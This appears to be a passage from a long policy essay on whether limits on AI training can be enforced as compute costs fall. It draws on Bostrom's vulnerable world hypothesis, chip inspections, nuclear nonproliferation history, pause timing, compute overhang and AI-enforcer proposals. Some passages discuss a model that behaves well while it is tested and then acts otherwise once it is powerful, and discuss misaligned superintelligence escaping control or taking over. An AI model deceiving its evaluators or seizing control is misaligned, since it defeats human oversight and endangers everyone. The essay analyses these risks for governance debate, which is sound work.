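| One gaming card from 2025 | 54 | 13 | 6.2 |
| One new gaming card, if their speed doubles every 2.5 years | 26 | 10 | 5.5 |

If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, home computers will become a problem for enforcement in ten to thirteen years. If research restrictions slowed that fall to 1.3-fold a year and gaming cards stopped improving, it would take over fifty years. Closely monitoring a few thousand researchers could therefore spare everyone else from similar surveillance for decades.

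### Bostrom's easy nukes

If a home computer were enough, and officials could not trust people to leave the blocker in place, they might have to watch everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, is the best-known account of what this would involve. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

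An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep this secret. But to persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

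Banning the materials instead would have been hard to enforce, because metal is everywhere and pieces of glass would have littered the landscape even after police confiscated the windows. Enforcement would have meant paid informants, frequent raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

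The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

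- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough, so the general remedies are preventive policing that would stop nearly every attempt and global governance strong enough to bind every state.

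To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a deliberately Orwellian "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people supervise the officers to prevent abuse.

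Bostrom calculates that if a tag cost around $140 per person a year, everyone in the world could wear one for less than 1 percent of world output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year, over 400 times the cost of the data-centre inspectors above. False alarms would add to the cost. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to check 820,000 innocent people every day.

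Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and whether surveillance or world government would be good overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about his argument, complains that critics often miss this, and reads Bostrom as calling mass surveillance necessary only in extreme cases, such as a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. Another reply, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, urges people to look for alternatives first, and suggests that groups who want to end the world for its own sake are small and probably not very competent. Their lack of competence offers some reassurance only if causing a catastrophe takes skill, rather than just simple materials like glass and a battery.

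Training an AI is much easier to police than making an easy nuke. Bostrom notes that the surveillance needed depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how visible it is and whether officials can tell it apart from innocent behaviour. In the illustration above, a graphics card has to run at full speed for 100 days. Officials could catch that by checking each card once a month, without making anyone wear a camera. Running a leaked model is closer to making an easy nuke, because the model can give a harmful answer in seconds.

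Tags would also do little about the AI dangers governments face now. Bostrom separates technologies that let any individual cause a disaster from those that tempt a few powerful states or organisations to take huge risks, and gives the race to superintelligence as an example of the second. Better surveillance of citizens does not stop such a race, and Bostrom thinks it might even worsen conflict between states. Stopping the race requires agreement between governments. Preventive policing becomes relevant only once small groups can afford training.

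### The police state objection

Matthew Barnett cites the freedom tag to show how a global police state might enforce a pause on AI. He thinks a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need such a state, and cheaper training is only one of his reasons. He argues that a country that defected might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, so a pause would probably need a world government, which might have to fight countries that refused to join. He expects the damage to outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany. He would accept a police state to prevent an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that one is.

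Nora Belrose similarly argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that governments are unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. In the discussion that followed, Belrose guessed that an effective pause would carry a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny, compared with a 1 to 2 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from a failure to align AI.

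The conclusion depends almost entirely on those two guesses. The same reasoning would lead someone who put the risk from AI at 20 percent and the risk of tyranny at 5 percent to support a pause. The tyranny estimate is high because Belrose assumes enforcement would very likely need some form of global government. Belrose also gives some weight to an ordinary treaty with inspections, which would be far less dangerous.

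Quintin Pope, who also took part in the debate, worries that AI will strengthen the people already in charge. A government that wanted to read nearly all its citizens' messages once needed a huge number of censors, but a model no better than GPT-4 could do the work cheaply. AI development also favours whoever can afford the most computing. Pope suspects that societies cannot recover once power is concentrated beyond a certain point, and he considers rules that give a few people lasting access to better AI among the most dangerous. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), from fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, similarly argues that controlling powerful models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

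Pope's argument, however, only partly supports the police state objection. Pope thinks a pause that bound all the leading companies equally would probably spread power, because others could catch up, and that slower hardware progress might do the same. The danger is greatest when the rules exempt somebody. Power may also become concentrated without any ban. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres, and that the few who can afford these may capture all the value the systems create. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the inspectors' power against the power that AI companies and governments would gain if nobody limited them.

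Inspecting more computers also need not lead to a police state. Many democracies register cars and license guns, and still hold free elections. Even if a single gaming card became dangerous, governments could buy the cards back. At $500 each, 150 million cards would cost $75 billion once, compared with over $1 trillion a year for freedom tags. Taking people's property this way would be deeply unpopular, and people would hide some of the cards, but it would not require governments to record their lives.

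### Watching factories instead of people

Monitoring can stay limited to chips if governments control their production. Unlike the glass in Bostrom's story, which is already everywhere and which anyone can keep, AI chips come from a few factories, can't be made at home, and eventually fail. If every new chip capable of serious training went to a monitored building, the number elsewhere would fall each year as old ones failed. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for DNA synthesis, in which a few closely watched companies would make DNA to order and nobody else could buy the machines.

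For AI, this would mean that people could rent powerful computers but not own them. Gamers can already play on remote servers. The rule would have to cover gaming cards before they became dangerous, and China would have to apply it to its own factories. Customers would also have to trust the server companies, unless the monitoring kept customers' activity private.

Inspectors can check how an AI model was trained without seeing the model or its data. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they are training. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the model, but can't be used to reconstruct it. The owner keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors later have a trusted computer repeat a few segments of the run and check that the fingerprints match those the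 chips recorded. This tells them whether the owner described the run honestly.

Random checks like these work well against large violations. If forbidden work takes up a share *s* of all the work on registered chips, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is:

   *(1 − s)^n*

If a dangerous project makes up 1 percent of the computing being inspected, 300 random checks leave a 5 percent chance of missing it. If it makes up 0.01 percent, inspectors need about 30,000 checks for the same confidence. Smaller projects therefore require more checks, but the inspectors still see none of the owners' secrets.

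Bostrom describes a general version of this idea, called structured transparency, in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates and each official sees only what the task requires. These safeguards depend on governments wanting to keep them. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras might operate for years under strict warrants and then come under the control of people who abuse them. The same could happen to a reporting chip in every computer. Monitors in data centres are safer because a tyrant who controlled them would learn about companies' computing but not about what people say at home.

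The American and Soviet arms treaties are the best evidence that rivals will accept intrusive inspections. From 1988, American inspectors lived outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The START treaty, signed in 1991, continued monitoring at Votkinsk until 2009. It also allowed a dozen kinds of inspection and required each side to broadcast most of its missile test data unencrypted. Under its successor, New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two sides made 328 in total. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile of their choice, but the host could cover each warhead to hide its design.

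The inspectors visited factories and military bases, and no one had to watch private citizens. Each government let them in because it wanted the same access to the other side's sites. A Votkinsk-style gate at every advanced chip factory would be a small intrusion by comparison.

The treaties also left out what inspectors could not check. They limited missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them, but not warheads in storage, which are much easier to hide. A chip fits in a pocket, so it is also easier to smuggle past a gate than a missile. Inspections lasted only as long as the two governments wanted them. They stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

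Finally, an imperfect limit can still delay a dangerous model. If *N* groups try to train one each year and inspectors stop a share *p* of them, the average wait for the first success is:

   *1 / (N × (1 − p)) years*

If inspectors stop 99 percent of attempts to break the limits, ten attempts a year would produce one success every ten years on average, while 1,000 attempts a year would produce one about every five weeks. Inspectors could therefore tolerate some failures while only states and companies can afford to try, but they would need near-perfect surveillance once thousands of people can. Penalties help by reducing the number who try.

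### Why so few states built the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a test of the general claim that a limit must collapse or become tyrannical once the forbidden technology is cheap and easy to hide. In the early decades of the Cold War, the United States enriched its uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of fine barriers. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a description of an early plant that used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning the gas very fast, and engineers connect many of them in a cascade so that each stage enriches it a little more. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion for the same result.

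American officials saw the danger by 1960, when Union Carbide studied it for the Atomic Energy Commission in a report later published by the National Security Archive (2012). The company estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion, and would fit in a modest building that outsiders would struggle to detect. It estimated that a highly industrial country could produce bomb material in about five years, and a non-industrial one in about eight with help from a more advanced country. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people then built a working cascade within 15 months.

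Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* and found that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. He estimated that a plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very few people and little technology.

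Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Pakistan is the clearest example of a country that built them with centrifuges, using designs A. Q. Khan stole from a Dutch plant in the 1970s. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The number of countries able to build a bomb grew much faster than the number that built one, even without a world police state to stop them.

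Kemp's main explanation is that most governments did not want the bomb enough. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says countries such as Sweden and Italy were content to know they could build one if needed. They valued good relations with the United States and its allies more than a weapon, and nearly all states had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one. Kemp concludes that technology controls cannot hold forever and that governments should address the fears and ambitions that make states want the bomb.

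Motives were only part of the explanation. American protection gave allies less reason to build their own weapons, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran kept its centrifuge programme largely secret until 2002, then faced years of inspections and sanctions once it was exposed. It still had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment sites in 2025. Inspections gave other countries time to respond, even though it was still possible to build centrifuges. Some governments also lacked the organisation for a long technical project. Kemp gives Libya, and possibly Iraq, as examples.

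This record makes it hard to say how much technology controls contributed. Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict technology or to influence motives. Pakistan's success is weaker evidence against controls than it looks, because the United States put other Cold War aims first and made little effort to stop it. Restraint can also end when a country becomes less secure. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) names Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as countries developing nuclear energy whose dangerous surroundings may give them reasons to want the bomb.

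### Where AI differs from the bomb

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that arms control is a good model for AI rules but a poor model for enforcing them. He reasons that nuclear weapons need rare materials and visible facilities, while AI needs data, algorithms, chips and skilled people, which are spread across the world economy. This contrast makes nuclear enforcement look easier than it was, since Kemp found that hidden centrifuges were extremely hard to detect. It also overlooks chipmaking, which is far more concentrated than the workshops that can make a basic centrifuge.

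Centrifuges cut the electricity needed to enrich uranium about fiftyfold. Kemp points out that the technology needed for a bomb has since stayed the same, while countries have become more capable. Governments had decades to build alliances, treaties and inspections around the centrifuge. If the computing needed to train a given AI falls by a factor of three each year, it will drop fiftyfold in less than four years and then keep falling.

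Giving up advanced AI would also cost a country far more than giving up nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still run reactors, and nobody makes much money from a bomb. Advanced AI could bring enormous wealth, so even a government with no wish to threaten anyone has a reason to build it. But unlike a bomb, which is built to kill its owner's enemies, a superintelligence that escaped control might also kill its makers. Leaders who believed this would have much less reason to defect from a treaty, so persuading them may help as much as better inspections.

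Private companies build most advanced AI, while only states are thought to have had nuclear weapons. Large companies can be easier to restrain than states. Amir notes that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off its most capable models for everyone after an order from the US Commerce Department. But alliances and sanctions do not work on small groups and individuals. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or many thousands, and halving their number would help only if it left too few to cause the disaster. Kemp's remedy could therefore restrain governments for a long time, but it would fail once training a dangerous model was cheap enough for anyone to try.

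Software also removes the gap between knowing how to build a weapon and having one. After Khan stole the centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to build a plant and run it for years, whereas someone who stole a trained model could use it the same day. Kemp thinks it is far better for a country to be able to build a bomb than to have an arsenal under military control. Similarly, a country with idle chips and skilled researchers could build a dangerous model but does not yet have one. Once it trains one, a single employee could copy it onto a portable drive.

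## Whether limits need to last for ever

Premise 6, that a limit on AI must last indefinitely, is true only if the aim is to prevent superintelligence from ever existing. A government might instead want time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, or to build defences before dangerous models spread. In both cases the limit can end once the work is done.

Few people in this debate want limits on AI to last for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, propose a ban with no end date. But Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Scher and colleagues also intend their treaty to end one day. Most of these writers therefore use "indefinite" to mean that nobody knows the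 end date yet, whereas the argument for enforcement by an AI needs a permanent limit.

A permanent limit would also be far harder to keep than a long one. If it has a chance *f* of failing each year, the chance that it lasts *N* years is:

   *(1 − f)^N*

If a limit has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years but is more likely than not to fail within 70. Falling training costs worsen these odds by raising the yearly chance of failure over time.

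Permanent limits would also have drawbacks. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but he thought a world that never got AI had a better than even chance of extinction or severe decline within a century. These are one writer's guesses, but they show why even people who fear AI may want a limit to end.

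### Time to make superintelligence safe

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models, and further development would take place in a single project under global monitoring. Leaders might also first want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

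They expect this could take decades, and think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their reasoning is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt that they can cut short. They don't derive either figure from a model of research progress.

Bostrom does calculate how long a delay is worth, counting only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest case, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

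   *(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. Waiting may be better still if research is making the launch safer. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which research shrinks the remaining risk (about 0.105 if it removes a tenth each year). Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

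   *P = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)*

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it removes nine tenths, the best delay is less than two years. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Bostrom's own results follow this pattern, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. But if the risk starts at 95 percent and research is expected to remove a twentieth of what remains each year, the best delay is 21 years. Much of the disagreement about how long a halt should last comes from different estimates of the starting risk and of how fast research reduces it, and nobody has measured either.

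Leaving out future generations also greatly shortens the delay that is worthwhile. Bostrom showed in earlier work that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

Enforcement may not last as long as the research takes. In the earlier illustration, a limit that missed sites of 10,000 chips held for about three years when the number of chips needed fell threefold each year. It held for over thirty years only if research restrictions slowed the fall to 1.3-fold a year and inspectors could find every group of more than 16 chips. A five-year halt therefore needs either effective research restrictions or very good control of chips, and a halt of several decades needs both.

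Some proposals involve much shorter limits. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers stop just before they reach dangerous AI and wait for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals. Stopping that late helps because safety researchers learn more from stronger models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that the two countries could pause together for perhaps a couple of years. Bostrom favours a similar approach of developing advanced AI quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again.

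A late pause, however, may start only after somebody has trained a dangerous model, since nobody can reliably recognise the last safe moment.

### Knowing when to stop waiting

The main objection to an alignment pause is that no test could show it is safe to resume. A model that knew it was being tested might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. A sufficiently capable model might be dangerous even inside the regulator's test environment. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark accept that people may be unable to build the tools to tell whether alignment is improving or getting worse as models build their successors.

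The draft treaty's exit conditions have the same problem. Under its cap of 10^24 FLOP, researchers would build their track record mostly on fairly weak models. Yet Scher and colleagues also argue that much harder problems are likely to appear only at advanced levels, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, success on weak models is limited evidence about strong ones, and experts could keep disagreeing about what it shows for as long as the treaty lasted.

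A limit on AI need not be permanent. Governments approve drugs and aircraft without proof that they are harmless, and they could lift an AI limit once the remaining risk seemed lower than the risk of keeping it. They would need rules for making that judgement. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Bostrom says that better tests are useful only if leaders are willing to act on the results.

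Governments may end the halt out of fear before research has made it unnecessary. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might come to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that expected to lose a race against a secret project might resume development with alignment unsolved. The weakness of premise 6 is therefore only partly reassuring, because even though the limit need not last for ever, it might end before anyone knows how to replace it.

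### The jump when a limit ends

When a limit ends, developers can also have far more computing power than they had when it began, a build-up known as a compute overhang. The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends, and capabilities might rise extremely fast until they return to their earlier trend. A sudden jump would take away the chance that gradual progress gives people to find faults in weaker systems first.

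New training methods can pile up alongside the chips. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer could buy for the same money when a limit ended:

| What happens during the limit | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold | 1,300 times | 1.7 million times |
| Methods improve 3-fold, chips stay the same | 240 times | 59,000 times |
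| Methods stay the same, chips improve 1.4-fold | 5 times | 29 times |
| Methods improve 1.3-fold, chips stay the same | 4 times | 14 times |

Research restrictions and a halt to new chip designs would therefore make a limit last longer and end less abruptly. The worst case is a weak limit that stops large training runs while research and chip development continue.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it also matters whether a developer would catch up after a pause to where it would have been or only resume its old rate of progress, and whether governments would lift the limit gradually. If they raised a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP tenfold each year, developers would need almost three years to get back to the scale of Grok 4, and governments could stop raising it if something went wrong. Nora Belrose, quoted in *Pause For Thought*, objects that countries outside the pause would be catching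 up, so governments would be under pressure to lift the limit all at once. A gradual exit therefore needs almost as much international agreement as the halt did.

History gives little support to the overhang argument. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for similar jumps elsewhere and finds none. Discussion of the essay turned up one possible exception, the American navy between the world wars, but tonnage figures for most other great powers show no such jump. AI Impacts suggests that AI might still be different. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so little builds up while that research is stopped. AI progress may be limited by computing, which could get cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

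Developers have little spare computing at present. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several frontier companies were worried in spring 2026 that they had bought too little. So an overhang would have to build up during the halt. This could happen without chips sitting idle, because the draft treaty would let companies keep buying chips to run existing models, and they could switch those chips to training on the day the limit ended.

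Stopping only one source of progress can backfire. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unspent money, better hardware and better software as three separate overhangs. In its simple model, if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency can make the takeoff faster, because developers will have the hardware to run more AI researchers when it starts. This is a reason to limit chips and research together, and to fear a limit that collapses without warning, since nobody would then be controlling how developers used the accumulated overhangs.

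### Time to build defences

A limit could instead give people time to prepare for dangerous models that will eventually be common. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such preparation might work even though training keeps getting cheaper. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computing:

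   *p = f_a(f_h(i))*

*f_h* converts dollars into operations, and *f_a* converts operations into performance. Both improve every year. As a result, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model (the performance effect).

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today, and that the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, threefold from better methods and 1.4-fold from better chips. A company with $10 million can afford it after about three years, and a person with $10,000 after eight. But by then, $1 billion buys 100,000 times as much effective compute as it does today. The biggest spenders still reach each new dangerous capability first, and they have much stronger models to defend against the older ones. For example, they could use these models to search important software for flaws before weaker models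 find them.

This advantage has limits. In some fields, better models eventually stop being more useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing there. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, everyone else catches up. The leaders can still run more copies of their models, but that helps only where the number of copies matters. Attackers may also have an easier task than defenders. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could readily find cures for poisons designed with a weaker one.

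In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which always needs enormous resources, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which soon becomes cheap. Someone worried about terrorists making smallpox is worried about a fixed capability. Toner argues that trying to keep such a capability scarce for ever would become more invasive and less effective over time, so governments should use the buffer to prepare.

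On current lags, the buffer is only about four to seven months for anyone who can run a large open-weight model, and around a year for someone with a good gaming card. In 2025 Toner gave a rougher figure of a couple of years for the move from a world-class cluster to a gaming laptop.

Toner suggests that governments and companies can gain time by delaying wide release and by predicting dangerous capabilities so that they can start preparing earlier. If nobody could download, steal or distil a dangerous model, a group with a thousandth of its developer's computing power would have to wait for better methods. That would take about six years if the computing needed fell threefold each year, and three years if it fell tenfold. A temporary limit on publishing weights could therefore extend the time available to prepare from months to years without banning frontier training, although one leak would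 end that extra time.

### Software, pathogens and superintelligence

Defenders have a real chance against attacks on software, because they can run the same tools on their own code and fix what they find. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that programs that find flaws automatically have beaten unaided experts for years. Although anyone could download those programs, they became mainly defensive tools.

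According to Favaro and Clark, the main delay in securing software is now repairing flaws, not finding them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. A four-month buffer protects a browser company that can update its users within days, but it does much less for a hospital or power company with old equipment that nobody has updated for years.

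The outlook for pathogens is more uncertain. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These measures work whether the instructions come from an AI or a textbook. Toner also lists stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. Masks can be ready within a year, but new drugs may take much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly, but approval still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than most of today's buffers.

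Toner says her argument does not cover a misaligned superintelligence, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that developers could hardly use a model for defence if they couldn't control it. Even if every leading company recognised the danger and refused to deploy such a model, the access effect would eventually let somebody less careful build one. Preparation can limit the damage from an attack that people survive and learn from, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to learn from it.

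### Resilience instead of restriction

Some writers would make preparation the main policy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They want governments to also reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

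Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a powerful but ordinary invention. They define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm and argue that nonproliferation weakens it. A society that relies on keeping models secret has a single point of failure. If someone leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train, everyone is exposed at once, with few other defences in place. If only a few models are in use, a flaw in one affects every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Windows.

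Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever happens with AI: protecting democratic institutions such as the press, building technical expertise in government, and direct measures such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes releasing open models and making AI widely available to defenders. They admit that measures in this fourth group might make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend them cautiously for now. This is a large concession, because it means the best policy against ordinary misuse could be the wrong one if superintelligence is close.

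The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay on this point. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that assurances about what it can't do will no longer apply.

Scher and colleagues reply that society cannot withstand some attacks. Defending against an attack, perhaps including one with biological weapons, may cost far more than carrying it out. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get capable models before anyone has strengthened vulnerable systems. Superintelligence could also produce new weapons, and Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would be too hard to defend against. For example, if defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of coping with each of ten new kinds of attack, they would have only about a 35 percent chance of coping with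 all ten.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for restriction, since a limit has to prevent every leak and every secret project. If one failure is fatal, neither policy is good enough alone. Where society can recover from failures, resilience is the better main defence because it still helps after a model has escaped. For software, resilience looks clearly preferable to a permanent ban. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They blame the lack of investment in resilience on governments' weakness at ordinary policymaking.

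### Defence depends on the progress that a halt forbids

A halt on training cannot simply be combined with a defence led by stronger models, because the defenders' advantage comes from the performance effect, which requires somebody to keep training better models. A legal cap on training is an artificial performance ceiling. Law-abiding developers stop at the cap while cheaper training lets everyone else reach it. If a violator then goes past the cap, the defenders may have the weaker model.

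Governments could license one monitored project to build stronger models for defence, but others might steal or distil those models. They could instead use a halt to strengthen defences that don't need better AI, such as by fixing known software flaws, screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks. Existing models can already help with some of this work, which would still be useful after the halt ended.

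Another possibility is to keep developing AI while preparing the means to stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes" and argues that governments should at least have the option in case stronger evidence shows they need it. Favaro and Clark also want that option and expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Registering chips and training inspectors now would make a later halt much quicker to impose.

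But limits of this kind become less effective the longer governments wait to impose them. If governments waited two years before imposing the three-year limit in the earlier illustration, it would hold for only about one year.

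## Enforcement by an aligned superintelligence

Premise 7 is that only an aligned superintelligence could enforce a lasting limit on AI. Such a system could plausibly do this once it exists. The claim that nothing weaker could is doubtful, because it mostly assumes that the enforcer has to act without help from the governments it polices.

### Singletons, nannies and pivotal acts

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom thought such a machine might be almost unnoticeable in daily life if it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security. He also described how a singleton could arise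 if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used that lead to stop others from catching up.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) turned this into a rough design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. The AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a huge number of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Before the handover, people would work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

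Goertzel's premises closely resemble the argument from falling costs. He thought that nobody could halt technological progress, that people would be able to do more and more damage with less money and education, and that governments would become less able to watch them. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while improving itself. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. They were probably right. Goertzel compared the gap between the nanny and people to the gap between people and apes, and an AI that far ahead of us could do terrible harm if its goals were slightly wrong. He admitted there was no perfect way to specify those goals.

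In his essay, Goertzel also treats a permanent limit as undesirable, so he supports an AI enforcer only for a temporary limit. The abstract of the later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a nanny that prevents runaway AI progress forever.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tied the idea to falling costs in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. He argued that because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, ever weaker groups will be able to build an AGI that destroys the world. He predicted that five other groups will be able to do so two years after the leader can. Restraint by every powerful group would only delay the danger, he wrote, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely. He concluded that the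 leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act", one very large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI. He did not recommend this, but offered it as a slight overestimate of the power required.

Yudkowsky also argued that any AI strong enough to stop every rival would be capable of killing everyone. Its makers would have to get its goals right at the first serious attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. He thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expected them to have neither. He made one of the best-known arguments for a superhuman enforcer, but he believes that nobody is on course to build a safe one.

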